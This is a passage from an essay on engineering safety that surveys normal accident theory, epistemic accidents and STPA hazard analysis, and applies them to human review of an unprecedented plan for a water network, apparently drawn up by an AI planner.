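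A similar failure had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at only 9 percent of capacity, and they found the valve before the core was damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox asked for a warning to be sent to every plant with the same equipment. After months of follow-up, the only answer they got from the customer-service division was an ambiguous remark at a water cooler.

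Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and it had no reasonable way of analysing them. This explains well why the warnings failed, but it doesn't show that the accident was unforeseeable. Michelson had described the central interaction without predicting which valves would be in the wrong position on a particular morning. The difficulty was deciding that his memo deserved more attention than thousands of other documents. Reviewers of an unprecedented plan would find this harder, since reviewers rely heavily on past accidents to judge which warnings to take seriously.

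### Counting the combinations

A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs of parts and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples. With 20 parts, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a patient team could discuss every pair. With 200 parts, there are 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures, and 200 parts form nearly 65 million sets of four.

Several parts are also often faulty at once. If each of the 200 parts is faulty 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, four or more are faulty about 14 percent of the time. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

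The sociologist John Downer (2010) explains Perrow's reasoning in *Anatomy of a Disaster* by arguing that billion-to-one coincidences become almost inevitable when a system has billions of opportunities for them. Suppose a plant has a billion possible fatal coincidences, all independent, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening during the plant's life. The chance that at least one happens is about 63 percent, even though an engineer would be right to call the risk from any one of them negligible.

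These numbers show that people can't examine every combination, but that doesn't prove they can't foresee the failure. Most parts don't affect each other. If 200 machines stand in a line and each affects only the next, there are 199 pairs to check instead of 19,900. Perrow accepts this, since he says surprises are unlikely even in a system with many parts if the parts are linked linearly.

One question can also cover many combinations. A reviewer who asks what happens when all 60 pumping stations lose the grid signal has dealt with that shared cause for every pair of stations. A computer can test far more combinations than a committee could review. At one second per simulation, it could test all 1.3 million triples in about 15 days, and a hundred computers could test the sets of four in just over a week.

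However, the simulator would include only the effects that somebody had thought to model. So the number of combinations seems to be a smaller obstacle than not knowing how the parts can affect each other.

### A well-tested belief that was false

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands, lost an 18-foot section of its cabin at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died.

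Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a tear in its skin. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A tear was supposed to turn when it reached a strap, so that the skin would flap open and let the air out without destroying the structure. The design allowed for tears up to 40 inches long, based on an estimate of the damage a broken engine blade could do. Engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin tore as they expected. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, and found no major cracks.

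Downer explains why these tests missed the danger. The test fuselage was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had spent those years in warm sea air. Salt water had seeped between its badly bonded aluminium sheets and corroded them, which put stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivet holes and then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. They had not allowed for a whole row of cracks joining up.

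In Perrow's scheme this is a component failure accident, because one structure failed from a known cause, metal fatigue, and so it should have been preventable. Downer disagrees and calls it an *epistemic accident*, one caused by a design assumption that engineers had good reason to believe but that turned out to be false. More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because the test repeated the pressurising but left out the salt, the age and the bad bonding. The engineers designed it that way because they thought fatigue depended mainly on how often an aircraft was pressurised.

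The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance. Downer admits that some readers will prefer a more conventional explanation than his, but says his argument doesn't depend on this case. Engineers have to act on beliefs that no test can fully confirm, and some reasonable beliefs will be false, so some accidents of this kind must happen. This argument is hard to deny, but it doesn't show how often such accidents happen, and Downer doesn't claim that they are common.

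### Why this is worse for new designs

Perrow's argument is about how a system is put together, so it applies to old and new chemical plants alike. Reviewers can therefore expect few system accidents from a simple design with plenty of slack, even if nobody has built anything like it.

Downer's epistemic accidents can happen in simple systems too. An aircraft panel made of a new composite material is simple, but engineers have decades of experience with how aluminium ages and much less with the composite. He expects epistemic accidents to be more likely the further a design goes beyond established theory and experience. An unprecedented plan could therefore be simple and loosely coupled and still rest on a false belief.

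Epistemic accidents also tend to recur until someone discovers the mistake. The exact sequence at Three Mile Island might never happen again, but Downer thinks other 737s of similar age would have failed as Aloha's did. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up over the sea, and investigators could not explain why. They learned that the corners of the square windows were concentrating stress only after another Comet broke up four months later. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, attributes much of the safety of modern airliners to such lessons. Manufacturers learned from tens of millions of flights and kept their designs similar enough for old lessons to apply to new aircraft. Reviewers of a superhuman planner's proposal might have no comparable history to learn from.

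A false belief is particularly hard to find when the designer and the reviewer share it. Downer argues that this happened at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which a tsunami overwhelmed in 2011. The original engineers underestimated the largest earthquake possible off the coast, and the regulators' models for checking the flood defences used the same assumption. He concedes that seismologists may have known by 2011 that this assumption was wrong, which would make the disaster less clearly an epistemic accident.

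Reviewers can sometimes catch such a belief in time. In the 1990s a German company altered a common bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. According to Downer, the US Environmental Protection Agency's early tests used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon then tried the bacterium in living soil planted with wheat, and the wheat died within two weeks. People still dispute how close the company came to releasing the bacterium and whether it would have spread. But the researchers found the problem by making their test more like a real field, without an earlier disaster to learn from.

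Suppose the simulator for the water network assumes that old iron pipes wear out with age, when in fact frequent pressure changes loosen their joints. This mistake would affect every station, so water mains could burst across the whole region at about the same time. But a long enough trial at only 6 of the 60 stations would probably reveal the mistake, even though it would miss most interactions between stations. A reviewer worried about false assumptions should therefore ask for a longer trial, but finding interactions requires a trial at more stations.

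### Organisations that rarely fail

Another group of researchers, centred on the University of California at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They credited this record to shared safety goals, constant training, learning from near misses, and backups for both people and equipment, a view that became known as high reliability theory. They also thought these organisations could combine central control with freedom for people on the spot. Perrow doubts that this is possible in general. He argues that a tightly coupled system needs fast decisions from the centre, but that in a complex system only the people nearest to a fault may be able to understand it.

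Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the Berkeley researchers chose the wrong examples. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how the sectors affect each other, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. These systems are therefore neither very complex nor tightly coupled, and their safety seems to support Perrow. Dulac and colleagues add that the accident rate for carrier landings is fairly high.

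How these organisations became reliable matters more to someone reviewing an unprecedented plan. Two of the Berkeley researchers, La Porte and Consolini, quoted by Dulac and colleagues, write that the staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The staff could know this because their work changed slowly and they did it every day. A water company could train its operators just as carefully, but they would not yet have this knowledge on the first day of the new schedule.

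### Vague terms and ignored warnings

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes a more basic criticism. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he argues that the theory covers very few accidents, that its terms are poorly defined, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. He still called it problematic in a later survey of his field, *Issues in safety science*.

Perrow largely concedes the first point. *Accidents, Normal* excludes Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because he thinks people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. Downer defends Perrow by arguing that a theory can describe a small group of accidents correctly without explaining the rest. This is fair, but it means a reviewer can't learn much from the theory about the overall risk of a plan.

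The complaint about definitions is harder to answer, because writers who accept the theory apply it differently. Perrow classifies assembly lines as loosely coupled, while Downer calls them tightly coupled because one fault stops the whole line. Perrow also counts a faulty cargo door on the DC-10 airliner as a normal accident, and Downer disagrees. If specialists can't agree on how to classify an assembly line, reviewers will have trouble classifying a plan unlike anything that exists.

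Other critics think the theory excuses organisations too easily. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call it a misconception that the famous disasters came from inherently unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards but did nothing, because of commercial pressure, poor communication or an unwillingness to hear bad news. Three Mile Island fits this description quite well. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers.

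But this evidence is subject to hindsight bias. *Accidents, Normal* points out that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B without checking the plants that had both and ran safely. The known warnings also came from equipment that was already running, so even an organisation with excellent communication would have no such warnings to pass on about an untried plan.

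Perrow says organisations may instead produce what his colleague Lee Clarke called "fantasy documents". Clarke studied plans for emergencies with no real precedent, such as evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown or protecting Americans in an all-out nuclear war. He chose the term because the organisations extrapolated from minor incidents using unrealistic assumptions. Regulators accepted the plans anyway.

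### Preventing accidents without predicting them

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her co-authors think Perrow was right about complexity and coupling but too pessimistic about what engineers can do. Dulac and colleagues say he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (spare parts and backup systems). They agree with him that redundancy can make things worse. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

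Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or add interlocks that prevent two actions from happening together. These measures can stop a whole class of accidents, so nobody has to list every way in which one might begin. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which are useful whatever makes the ship sink. (Leveson has also developed her own method of hazard analysis, STPA.)

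Perrow's encyclopedia entry recommends some of the same things, including looser coupling, so the two sides are closer than this criticism suggests. They disagree mostly about whether owners will give up the efficiency that complexity and tight coupling often provide. Reviewers of the water network's plans could require a quarter of the usable water to stay in reserve, regardless of the controller's plan. This would protect customers against many faults that nobody has thought of, but it would cut the energy storage from about 109 megawatt-hours to 82.

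This seems to be the best answer to Perrow for a plan without precedent, but it works only if reviewers know what they are trying to prevent, as shipbuilders know that ships sink. A reserve of water protects against running dry, but it would not help if the new schedule stirred up old sediment and contaminated the supply.

### Testing the theory on refineries

Few researchers have tested Perrow's theory statistically. The main attempt is Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Sammarco explains the method in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005). Wolf treated each refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where pipes meet or staff control the flow. From these he calculated an index of complexity, which represented the largest number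 of states the refinery could be in. Refineries that were complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, also reported on 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997. He found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between a refinery's resources and its record of accidental releases. He suggested that managers' budget cuts, as well as the requirements of the process, may make coupling tight.

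These results support the view that Perrow's two properties are associated with more accidents. They give much weaker support to the claim that nobody could have foreseen those accidents, because a count of releases includes ordinary leaks as well as surprising interactions. A complicated refinery has more places to leak, and one that is short of money may maintain its valves badly.

Sammarco came closer to measuring predictability. He had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting system, then rate them in a questionnaire. They found the complex versions less predictable and harder to observe and use. Five of his 15 measures of the system's internal structure correlated with these ratings. But the participants were using the system rather than reviewing its design for flaws, and a lighting system is much simpler than a refinery.

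The year 2000 computer problem provided an unplanned test on a much larger scale. Many people feared that failures in old software would trigger one another around the world. *Accidents, Normal* reports that there were many failures, but they stayed isolated. Perrow credits the huge repair effort beforehand, but also concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

### Applying the theory to AI

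Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's grid. They considered AI models already very complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected several models together. They expected this to change and thought a normal accident would eventually happen. They also added two properties to Perrow's: AI is widely available, so it can fail in many places at once, and it is incomplete, meaning a model that works well in one setting may fail in another.

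The incidents Bianchi and colleagues cited are real, but most don't require Perrow's theory to explain them. In one, a translation system turned "Good morning" into "Attack them" and an innocent man got into trouble with the police. One system made an error and people acted on it. Children using Amazon's voice assistant to order toys without their parents' knowledge is a slightly better example, since the assistant connected speech recognition directly to a shop and a credit card. The more alarming case, a language model connected to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car, was a conference panellist's suggestion. Bianchi and colleagues said that AI had not yet caused a calamity of this kind. They also treated Chernobyl as a confirmation of the theory, although Perrow did not count it as a system accident.

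To reduce coupling in the car, they proposed a screen asking the user to confirm each operation. Confirmation adds slack only if the person has time to think. The water network's controller would revise its schedule every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and an operator who had to approve every revision would probably soon stop reading them.

Kroll and colleagues use observed failures to argue that testing a component can't establish that a whole system is safe. In one case, American health-care providers chose patients for extra care with a model that used past spending to measure how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias. This looks more like Downer's kind of failure than Perrow's, because it came from one mistaken assumption rather than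 several small faults combining. Their other example, Boeing's 737 MAX, involved conventional flight software. Boeing argued that the software's success in a military tanker showed it was safe, but it worked differently in the new aircraft, and pilots were not told about important differences before a series of fatal crashes.

Recent work on interacting AI agents is closer to Perrow's original concern, but much of it is still extrapolation. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) construct scenarios to look for dangers that arise from how agents affect each other. In one, AI agents trading electricity on a smart grid might make prices unstable by all following the same signals, or learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement. Darius and colleagues describe research on such risks as only beginning, and they show how these failures could happen but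 do not estimate how likely they are.

The first of these dangers could affect the water network directly. Suppose ten companies adopt similar plans, and each planner adds 50 megawatts of pumping whenever electricity is cheap. When the price drops, 500 megawatts of extra demand could arrive within minutes and use up the surplus that had made electricity cheap. Each plan might pass a careful review, because its reviewers would have no reason to look at the other nine.

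## Systems-theoretic hazard analysis for designs without a failure history

Leveson thinks engineers can use her method, *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), to find many dangerous interactions before they build anything. Like any other hazard analysis, STPA aims to identify scenarios that lead to losses so that engineers can prevent them (Leveson, 2013, *STPA Primer*). The analyst starts with the outcomes nobody wants rather than a list of past failures, works out who or what controls each part of the system, and asks how each command could lead to one of those outcomes. If this works, reviewers could use it on a plan unlike anything in their failure catalogues.

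### Safety as a matter of control

Most hazard analysis treats an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers try to make parts more reliable or put barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that this leaves out a growing number of accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. Software is the clearest case, because it doesn't wear out and usually causes an accident by doing what its programmers wanted in a situation they had misunderstood.

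Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and they warmed it with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which everyone had believed impossible, and produced gas. Meanwhile the liquid in a separation vessel had risen too high, so an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The automatic system and the relief valves worked as designed. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat.

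Leveson concludes that safety is a matter of control. Engineers decide on the limits a system must stay within, such as a maximum pressure, and make sure something enforces each one. Her theory of accidents, STAMP (system-theoretic accident model and processes), describes this with feedback loops. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives information back. It chooses its commands using a *process model*, its picture of the process's current state. A thermostat's process model is a single number, the temperature at the sensor. If the sensor hangs by a draughty window, it can be colder than the rest of the room, and the room can overheat even though the sensor, thermostat and boiler are all working correctly.

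### Losses and hazards

The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which Leveson wrote with John Thomas of MIT, divides the method into four steps. The analyst starts by listing the losses that stakeholders can't accept, and then the *hazards*, which STPA defines as system states that lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough.

The list of losses and hazards can be very short. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysed the backup cooling for a pool of used fuel at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. He listed one loss, the melting of the fuel, and two hazards, which were the water boiling down to the top of the fuel and a blockage in the channels through which water cools it.

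Reviewers of the plan to use a water network as a battery might list three losses: people fall ill, customers have no water, and pipes or property are damaged. They could then list four hazards.

| Hazard | Possible losses |
|---|---|
| A tank holds too little water to last until pumping can refill it | No water, illness |
| The pressure in a main exceeds what the pipe can bear | No water, damage |
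| The pressure in a main falls so low that dirty water leaks in from the ground | Illness |
| Fast or reversed flow stirs up old sediment | Illness |

Reviewers can list these states without knowing how they would come about, so the list doesn't depend on which parts have failed before. They can also turn each hazard into a limit on the system, such as requiring every tank to hold at least three hours' supply. But they do need to know something about water systems, because someone who had never heard of sediment in old pipes would have no reason to list the last hazard.

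### Who controls what

Next the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of the controllers in order of authority, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. A simple version for the water network has three levels.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in the control room | Override the scheduler, set reserve levels | Alarms, summaries of tank levels |
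| Scheduler (the central control software) | Start pumping, delay pumping, run a turbine | Tank levels, pressures, station status |
| Controller at each station | Switch the pump, move the valves | Pump speed, valve positions, local pressure |

The company's managers and the drinking-water regulator belong above the operators in the control structure, since they set the limits and receive the reports. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) included both groups when it applied an early version of STPA to the public water system in Ontario, Canada.

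Drawing the diagram can be useful even if the analysis stops there. Experts in the nuclear industry who discussed the method with Koivisto found the diagram the most useful part, because it combined information from many documents in one figure. He adds that people can often spot a dangerous interaction just by looking at it. In the water network, the diagram would show a line from the electricity grid to the scheduler, and lines from the scheduler to all 60 stations, including the two that back each other up.

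### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

The analyst then checks every command on the diagram for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some situation. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

One of the scheduler's commands is "delay pumping", which it sends to a station when electricity is expensive. All four possibilities apply.

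| Problem | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The scheduler lets a station start pumping when its neighbour has already brought their shared main close to the pressure limit | Pressure too high |
| Given | The scheduler delays pumping when the tank can't last until pumping resumes | Too little water |
| Mistimed | The command arrives just after the pump has started, and the sudden stop sends a surge down the main | Pressure too high |
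| Wrong duration | The delay continues after the tank has fallen below its three-hour reserve | Too little water |

An analyst can ask these questions about any command, even one that nobody has ever used, which is the main reason to expect the method to work on new designs. The number of questions also stays manageable. If each of the 60 stations receives eight different commands, there are 1,920 questions, but if the stations are much alike, 32 questions cover most of them.

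A command that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another, so the analyst has to specify when it is unsafe. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, developed a formal method that describes each unsafe control action by its controller, its command, whether the controller gives or withholds the command, and the context. The analyst lists the conditions that matter and considers every combination in a table. For the command "delay pumping", two true-or-false conditions produce four rows.

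| Tank | Shared main | If the scheduler delays pumping | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough water | Pressure normal | Safe | Safe |
| Enough water | Pressure near the limit | Safe | Pressure too high |
| Too little water | Pressure normal | Too little water | Safe |
| Too little water | Pressure near the limit | Too little water | Pressure too high |

In the bottom row, both choices are dangerous. Making the scheduler better at choosing between them would not help, so the designers have to keep the network out of that situation or give the scheduler another option, such as pumping slowly.

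In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas found the same kind of conflict in a nuclear plant, where operators close a valve on the main steam line if certain pipes rupture. Thomas combined four two-valued conditions into a table of 16 rows and showed that a program could fill it in from three rules. In seven rows, a pipe has ruptured and the other cooling systems are inadequate. Leaving the valve open is dangerous in these cases, but closing it cuts off the only cooling that still works.

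A computer can easily handle many more conditions than this. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 rows. But the computer can only combine conditions that somebody has named.

### A correct reading that is six hours old

In the last step, the analyst looks for *loss scenarios*, the reasons an unsafe control action might happen or a good command might not have its intended effect. In Koivisto's example of the second kind, an operator at Loviisa opens the right valves, but the pump breaks because there is air in the pipe and, during a severe accident, nobody can reach the valve that would let it out.

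For the water network, the analyst might ask why the scheduler would keep delaying pumping after a tank had fallen below its reserve. Suppose one tank supplies an area that uses 500 cubic metres of water an hour, so its three-hour reserve is 1,500 cubic metres. Its sensor reports the level every six hours, which was frequent enough when the pumps started twice a day on a fixed timetable. The scheduler treats the latest reading as the current level.

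1. At 14:00 the sensor correctly reports 3,600 cubic metres.
2. Electricity becomes expensive, and the scheduler delays pumping. It revises its schedule every five minutes, but each time it uses the figure of 3,600.
3. At 18:12 the tank falls to 1,500 cubic metres. From then on the delay is an unsafe control action. The low-level alarm stays silent because it uses the same reading.
4. At 20:00 the sensor reports 600 cubic metres, a little over an hour's supply. The scheduler orders the station to start pumping.
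5. The neighbouring tanks have the same sensors and are also low, so their stations try to start at the same time. Their shared main can't take all the pumps without exceeding its pressure limit, and the station controllers hold some of them back.
6. At 21:12 the tank runs dry.

The sensor reported the right level on time, the scheduler followed its rule, and the station controllers protected the main, so every component worked. An FMEA worksheet would probably have rows for a sensor that sends nothing or the wrong level, but not for one that works normally. A HAZOP team discussing "less level" could find the problem, although the guidewords don't point to the age of a reading. In STPA, the analyst asks whether each line of feedback could be wrong, missing or late, which raises the question of a reading's age much more directly.

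The designers could make the sensor report more often, or forbid the scheduler to use a reading more than ten minutes old. They could also put a switch in the tank that starts the pump at 1,500 cubic metres whatever the scheduler orders. The switch would also protect against many other scheduler faults. But several switches might start their pumps at once, so the analyst would have to return to the table and check the pressure.

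### A similar accident at Google

Google had an outage in 2021 for much the same reason. An automatic tool there monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces the allowance of services that use less than they have. The usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low, and it correctly calculated a new allowance from that figure. The system waited several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could object. But it sent no notice of the pending change, so nobody objected, and the service ran short of capacity.

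The engineers had focused on how the tool calculated allowances and looked much less at where its usage figures came from. They report the same imbalance in many of the systems they have since analysed with STPA. The case also shows why Leveson defines a hazard as a state. The system was in a hazardous state for weeks before anything went wrong, so there was plenty of time to correct it if anyone had been checking for that state.

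This example is weaker as evidence that STPA predicts accidents. Google's engineers say the scenario "quickly jumped out" when they analysed the tool, but they don't say whether they did the analysis before the outage. The flaw would be much easier to see after the outage.

### Comparisons with other methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analyzed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The students had two hours of training and two hours of work per task, and wrote down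 the safety requirements they found.

| Average per group | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA's lead in the number of requirements was statistically significant, but the results come from only nine group reports. The three percentages in the first row add up to 100, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner seem to have combined the lists and calculated each method's share of the total. A long list therefore scores well whatever its quality, and the row doesn't measure what share of the real dangers the students found. Some of STPA's lead also came from extra time, since it produced only about 10 percent more per minute than FMEA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly by using Leveson's own classification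 of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. They did not invent STPA, but they published other work on it with Leveson in the same year.

Leveson thinks the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP is one that Jamal and colleagues published in 2022. Before a fertiliser plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team studied its system for removing carbon dioxide and came up with 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because its design did not cut off a gas supply when another unit shut down, a requirement the HAZOP had missed. An STPA team then analysed the same system using only information from before the opening, without knowing about the fire. This team was less than half the size, spent less than half the time and knew the plant less well, but it anticipated the causes of the fire and the changes that would have prevented it. John Thomas seems to have co-written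 the paper, so this was probably not an independent test.

The comparison also favored STPA, because the researchers chose a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something important. If each method independently caught half of all serious flaws, STPA would catch half of the flaws that HAZOP missed, while HAZOP, by definition, would have caught none of them. STPA would then look far better even though the two methods were equally good. A fair comparison would also count the flaws that HAZOP catches and STPA misses.

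The same problem affects the exercises in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021). About 60 staff members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned STPA and practised it on real control systems. The systems had flaws that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked, but nobody told the participants about them. All the groups found real flaws, and groups of four or more gave the most consistent results. This suggests that newcomers can learn the method fairly quickly, at least with an expert on hand to answer questions about it.

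The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, tested several methods on a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system in a blind study, to see which could identify an accident. Thomas cites EPRI's 2013 research as evidence that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes, and describes the research as independent of the method's developers. But he also lists the blind study among the applications of his own formal version of STPA, so it is unclear how independent the study was. EPRI also concluded from its research that no single method was adequate for digital control systems, and it has since published a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

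Koivisto had no part in developing STPA, and his verdict on it is the least favourable. The Loviisa plant already had an FMEA of the backup cooling system, covering 40 failure modes across 27 components, and a risk model with four operator errors. STPA identified all of these and described the operator errors in more detail. He still concluded that the benefits did not justify the extra time for the plant's risk model, and that FMEA was probably better for failures of single components. He acknowledges that a simple system with hand-operated valves and little automation was poorly suited to showing the method's advantages. His study is good evidence that STPA covers familiar failures, but it did not test whether the method finds unfamiliar ones.

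Google has used STPA on the largest scale. Falzone and Thomas described a pilot there in 2021 that took two engineers. Google later reported hundreds of scenarios from analyses that each took engineer-weeks. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says that his team at Google prevented major incidents by using the method at the design stage. These practitioners are describing their own success, without a comparison group. It is hard to know how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage, or how many the engineers would have found without STPA.

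STPA probably finds some flaws that FMEA and HAZOP miss, especially in software and in the information that controllers receive. Teikari reached a similar conclusion in 2014. But none of these comparisons measures how many serious flaws STPA misses, which is what a reviewer most needs to know when an analysis finds nothing. The comparisons also cover only systems designed by people, so they don't test how well STPA works on plans made by AI.

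### What still depends on experience

People need much less experience to list losses than to list failures. Illness, dry taps and burst pipes are bad however they happen, and a new design doesn't usually create a new kind of harm. The health effects of leaded petrol are one exception. A reviewer who thought only about engines would not have listed them, though one who knew that lead was poisonous might have.

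Experience matters more for the loss scenarios. Thomas criticises fault trees because analysts have to think of the causes from their own knowledge and have no rule for when to stop. One fault tree for an aircraft warning system left out the possibility that the air traffic controller would not notice an alert. Much the same criticism applies to STPA. The analyst has a list of general causes to consider, including missing feedback, delays and conflicting commands from two controllers, but still has to think of the particular delay that matters. The general causes are also a very abstract kind of precedent, since engineers know from experience that feedback can be late.

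The Moerdijk explosion is a hard case for STPA. The designers and operators all believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. An analyst who shared this belief could have drawn a perfect control structure and still not listed the reaction as a scenario. Scientists had once shown the belief to be true, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind an analysis and checking whether they still hold. This might have worked here, but it only helps with assumptions that people notice they are making.

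Other Shell plants had also had similar incidents, though without an explosion. So even in Leveson's main example, a good record of past failures might have been the easiest way to prevent the accident. STPA could have drawn attention to the missing temperature display and to the outlet that trapped the gas, but the plant needed either the record or a new test to find out about the reaction itself.

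### When the planner describes its own plan

An analyst can examine only the commands and feedback that appear on the diagram. Koivisto based his diagram on plant documents and expert judgement, and the STPA team at the fertiliser plant could ask specific questions about the system. A superhuman planner might have written all the documents about its plan and might also be the only expert available to answer questions.

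Suppose the planner writes, correctly, that the scheduler receives the level of every tank. STPA would lead the reviewer to ask how old the readings can be. This partly answers Wentworth's worry that people won't know what to ask, but the method generates questions only about things the description mentions. If the planner leaves out that the grid operator can also start the turbines directly in an emergency, the diagram will have no line for this command, and the reviewer won't know to ask the four questions about it. The planner might leave this out without meaning to hide it, because it treated the arrangement as a detail of the electricity contract.

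For the water network, reviewers could draw their own diagram from the contracts, wiring drawings and software, compare it with the planner's, and investigate any line that appears on only one of them. This would be much harder for a plan that relies on science the reviewers don't know. Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century reader might be able to draw the parts of an air conditioner, but wouldn't know which pressures were dangerous.

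An author at the blog Entropic Thoughts used STPA to analyse an outage of Amazon's cloud service, working from the company's own summary. This shows that an outsider can do a good deal of the analysis from a maker's description. But Amazon wrote its summary after the outage, when it knew which parts of the system had mattered, whereas a planner describing an untried plan has to guess which parts will matter.

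Human reviewers already have a milder form of this problem. The staff in Thomas's exercises thought STPA would usefully complement their existing reviews, but they were cautious because the quality of an analysis depends on the skill of the people who do it, and they had no criteria for judging that skill. They were also unsure whether the design information would be good enough to analyse, and what other evidence they would need before calling a system safe.

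The timing of the analysis may matter less with an AI planner. Leveson wants engineers to use STPA before they have a detailed design, because changing a finished one is expensive and people then feel pressure not to find serious problems. A planner that could redraw the whole water scheme in an hour would remove much of that expense. Reviewers could reject a control structure and ask for a simpler one, although they would have to analyse each new version.

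### Why STPA gives no probabilities

Engineers often define risk as the probability of a failure combined with its severity. In STAMP, Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety limits. An STPA therefore ends with a list of scenarios and requirements, with no estimate of how likely each scenario is.

A pump has a failure rate because many similar pumps have run for years and some have broken. A mistake in the scheduler's rules has no failure rate of that kind, because the software does the same thing every time the same situation arises. In the example of the old reading, the tank falls below its reserve whenever the scheduler delays pumping for more than 4.2 hours after a report of 3,600 cubic metres. If electricity prices cause such a delay on ten afternoons a year, the tank will fall below its reserve ten times a year, even if the sensor never breaks.

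A reviewer can sometimes estimate how often a scenario will happen, but only after finding it and only with information from outside STPA. Without such estimates, it is hard to decide what to fix. Koivisto points out that STPA produces many scenarios even for a simple system and gives them all equal importance. This matters most for existing plants, whose owners can't afford to address every scenario. At the design stage, engineers can often remove a whole group of scenarios with one change.

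There have been several attempts to add numbers to STPA. Koivisto mentions a version with scores for setting priorities, and NEI, which represents the US nuclear industry, has proposed combining STPA with the results of probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers can also put unsafe control actions into a fault tree alongside ordinary failures and calculate the chance of an accident. But somebody would still have to guess the probabilities for the new parts of a plan, and the total could look more precise than it was. Reviewers also still wouldn't know how likely it is that the analysis has missed something.

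### AI deployments and automated analysis

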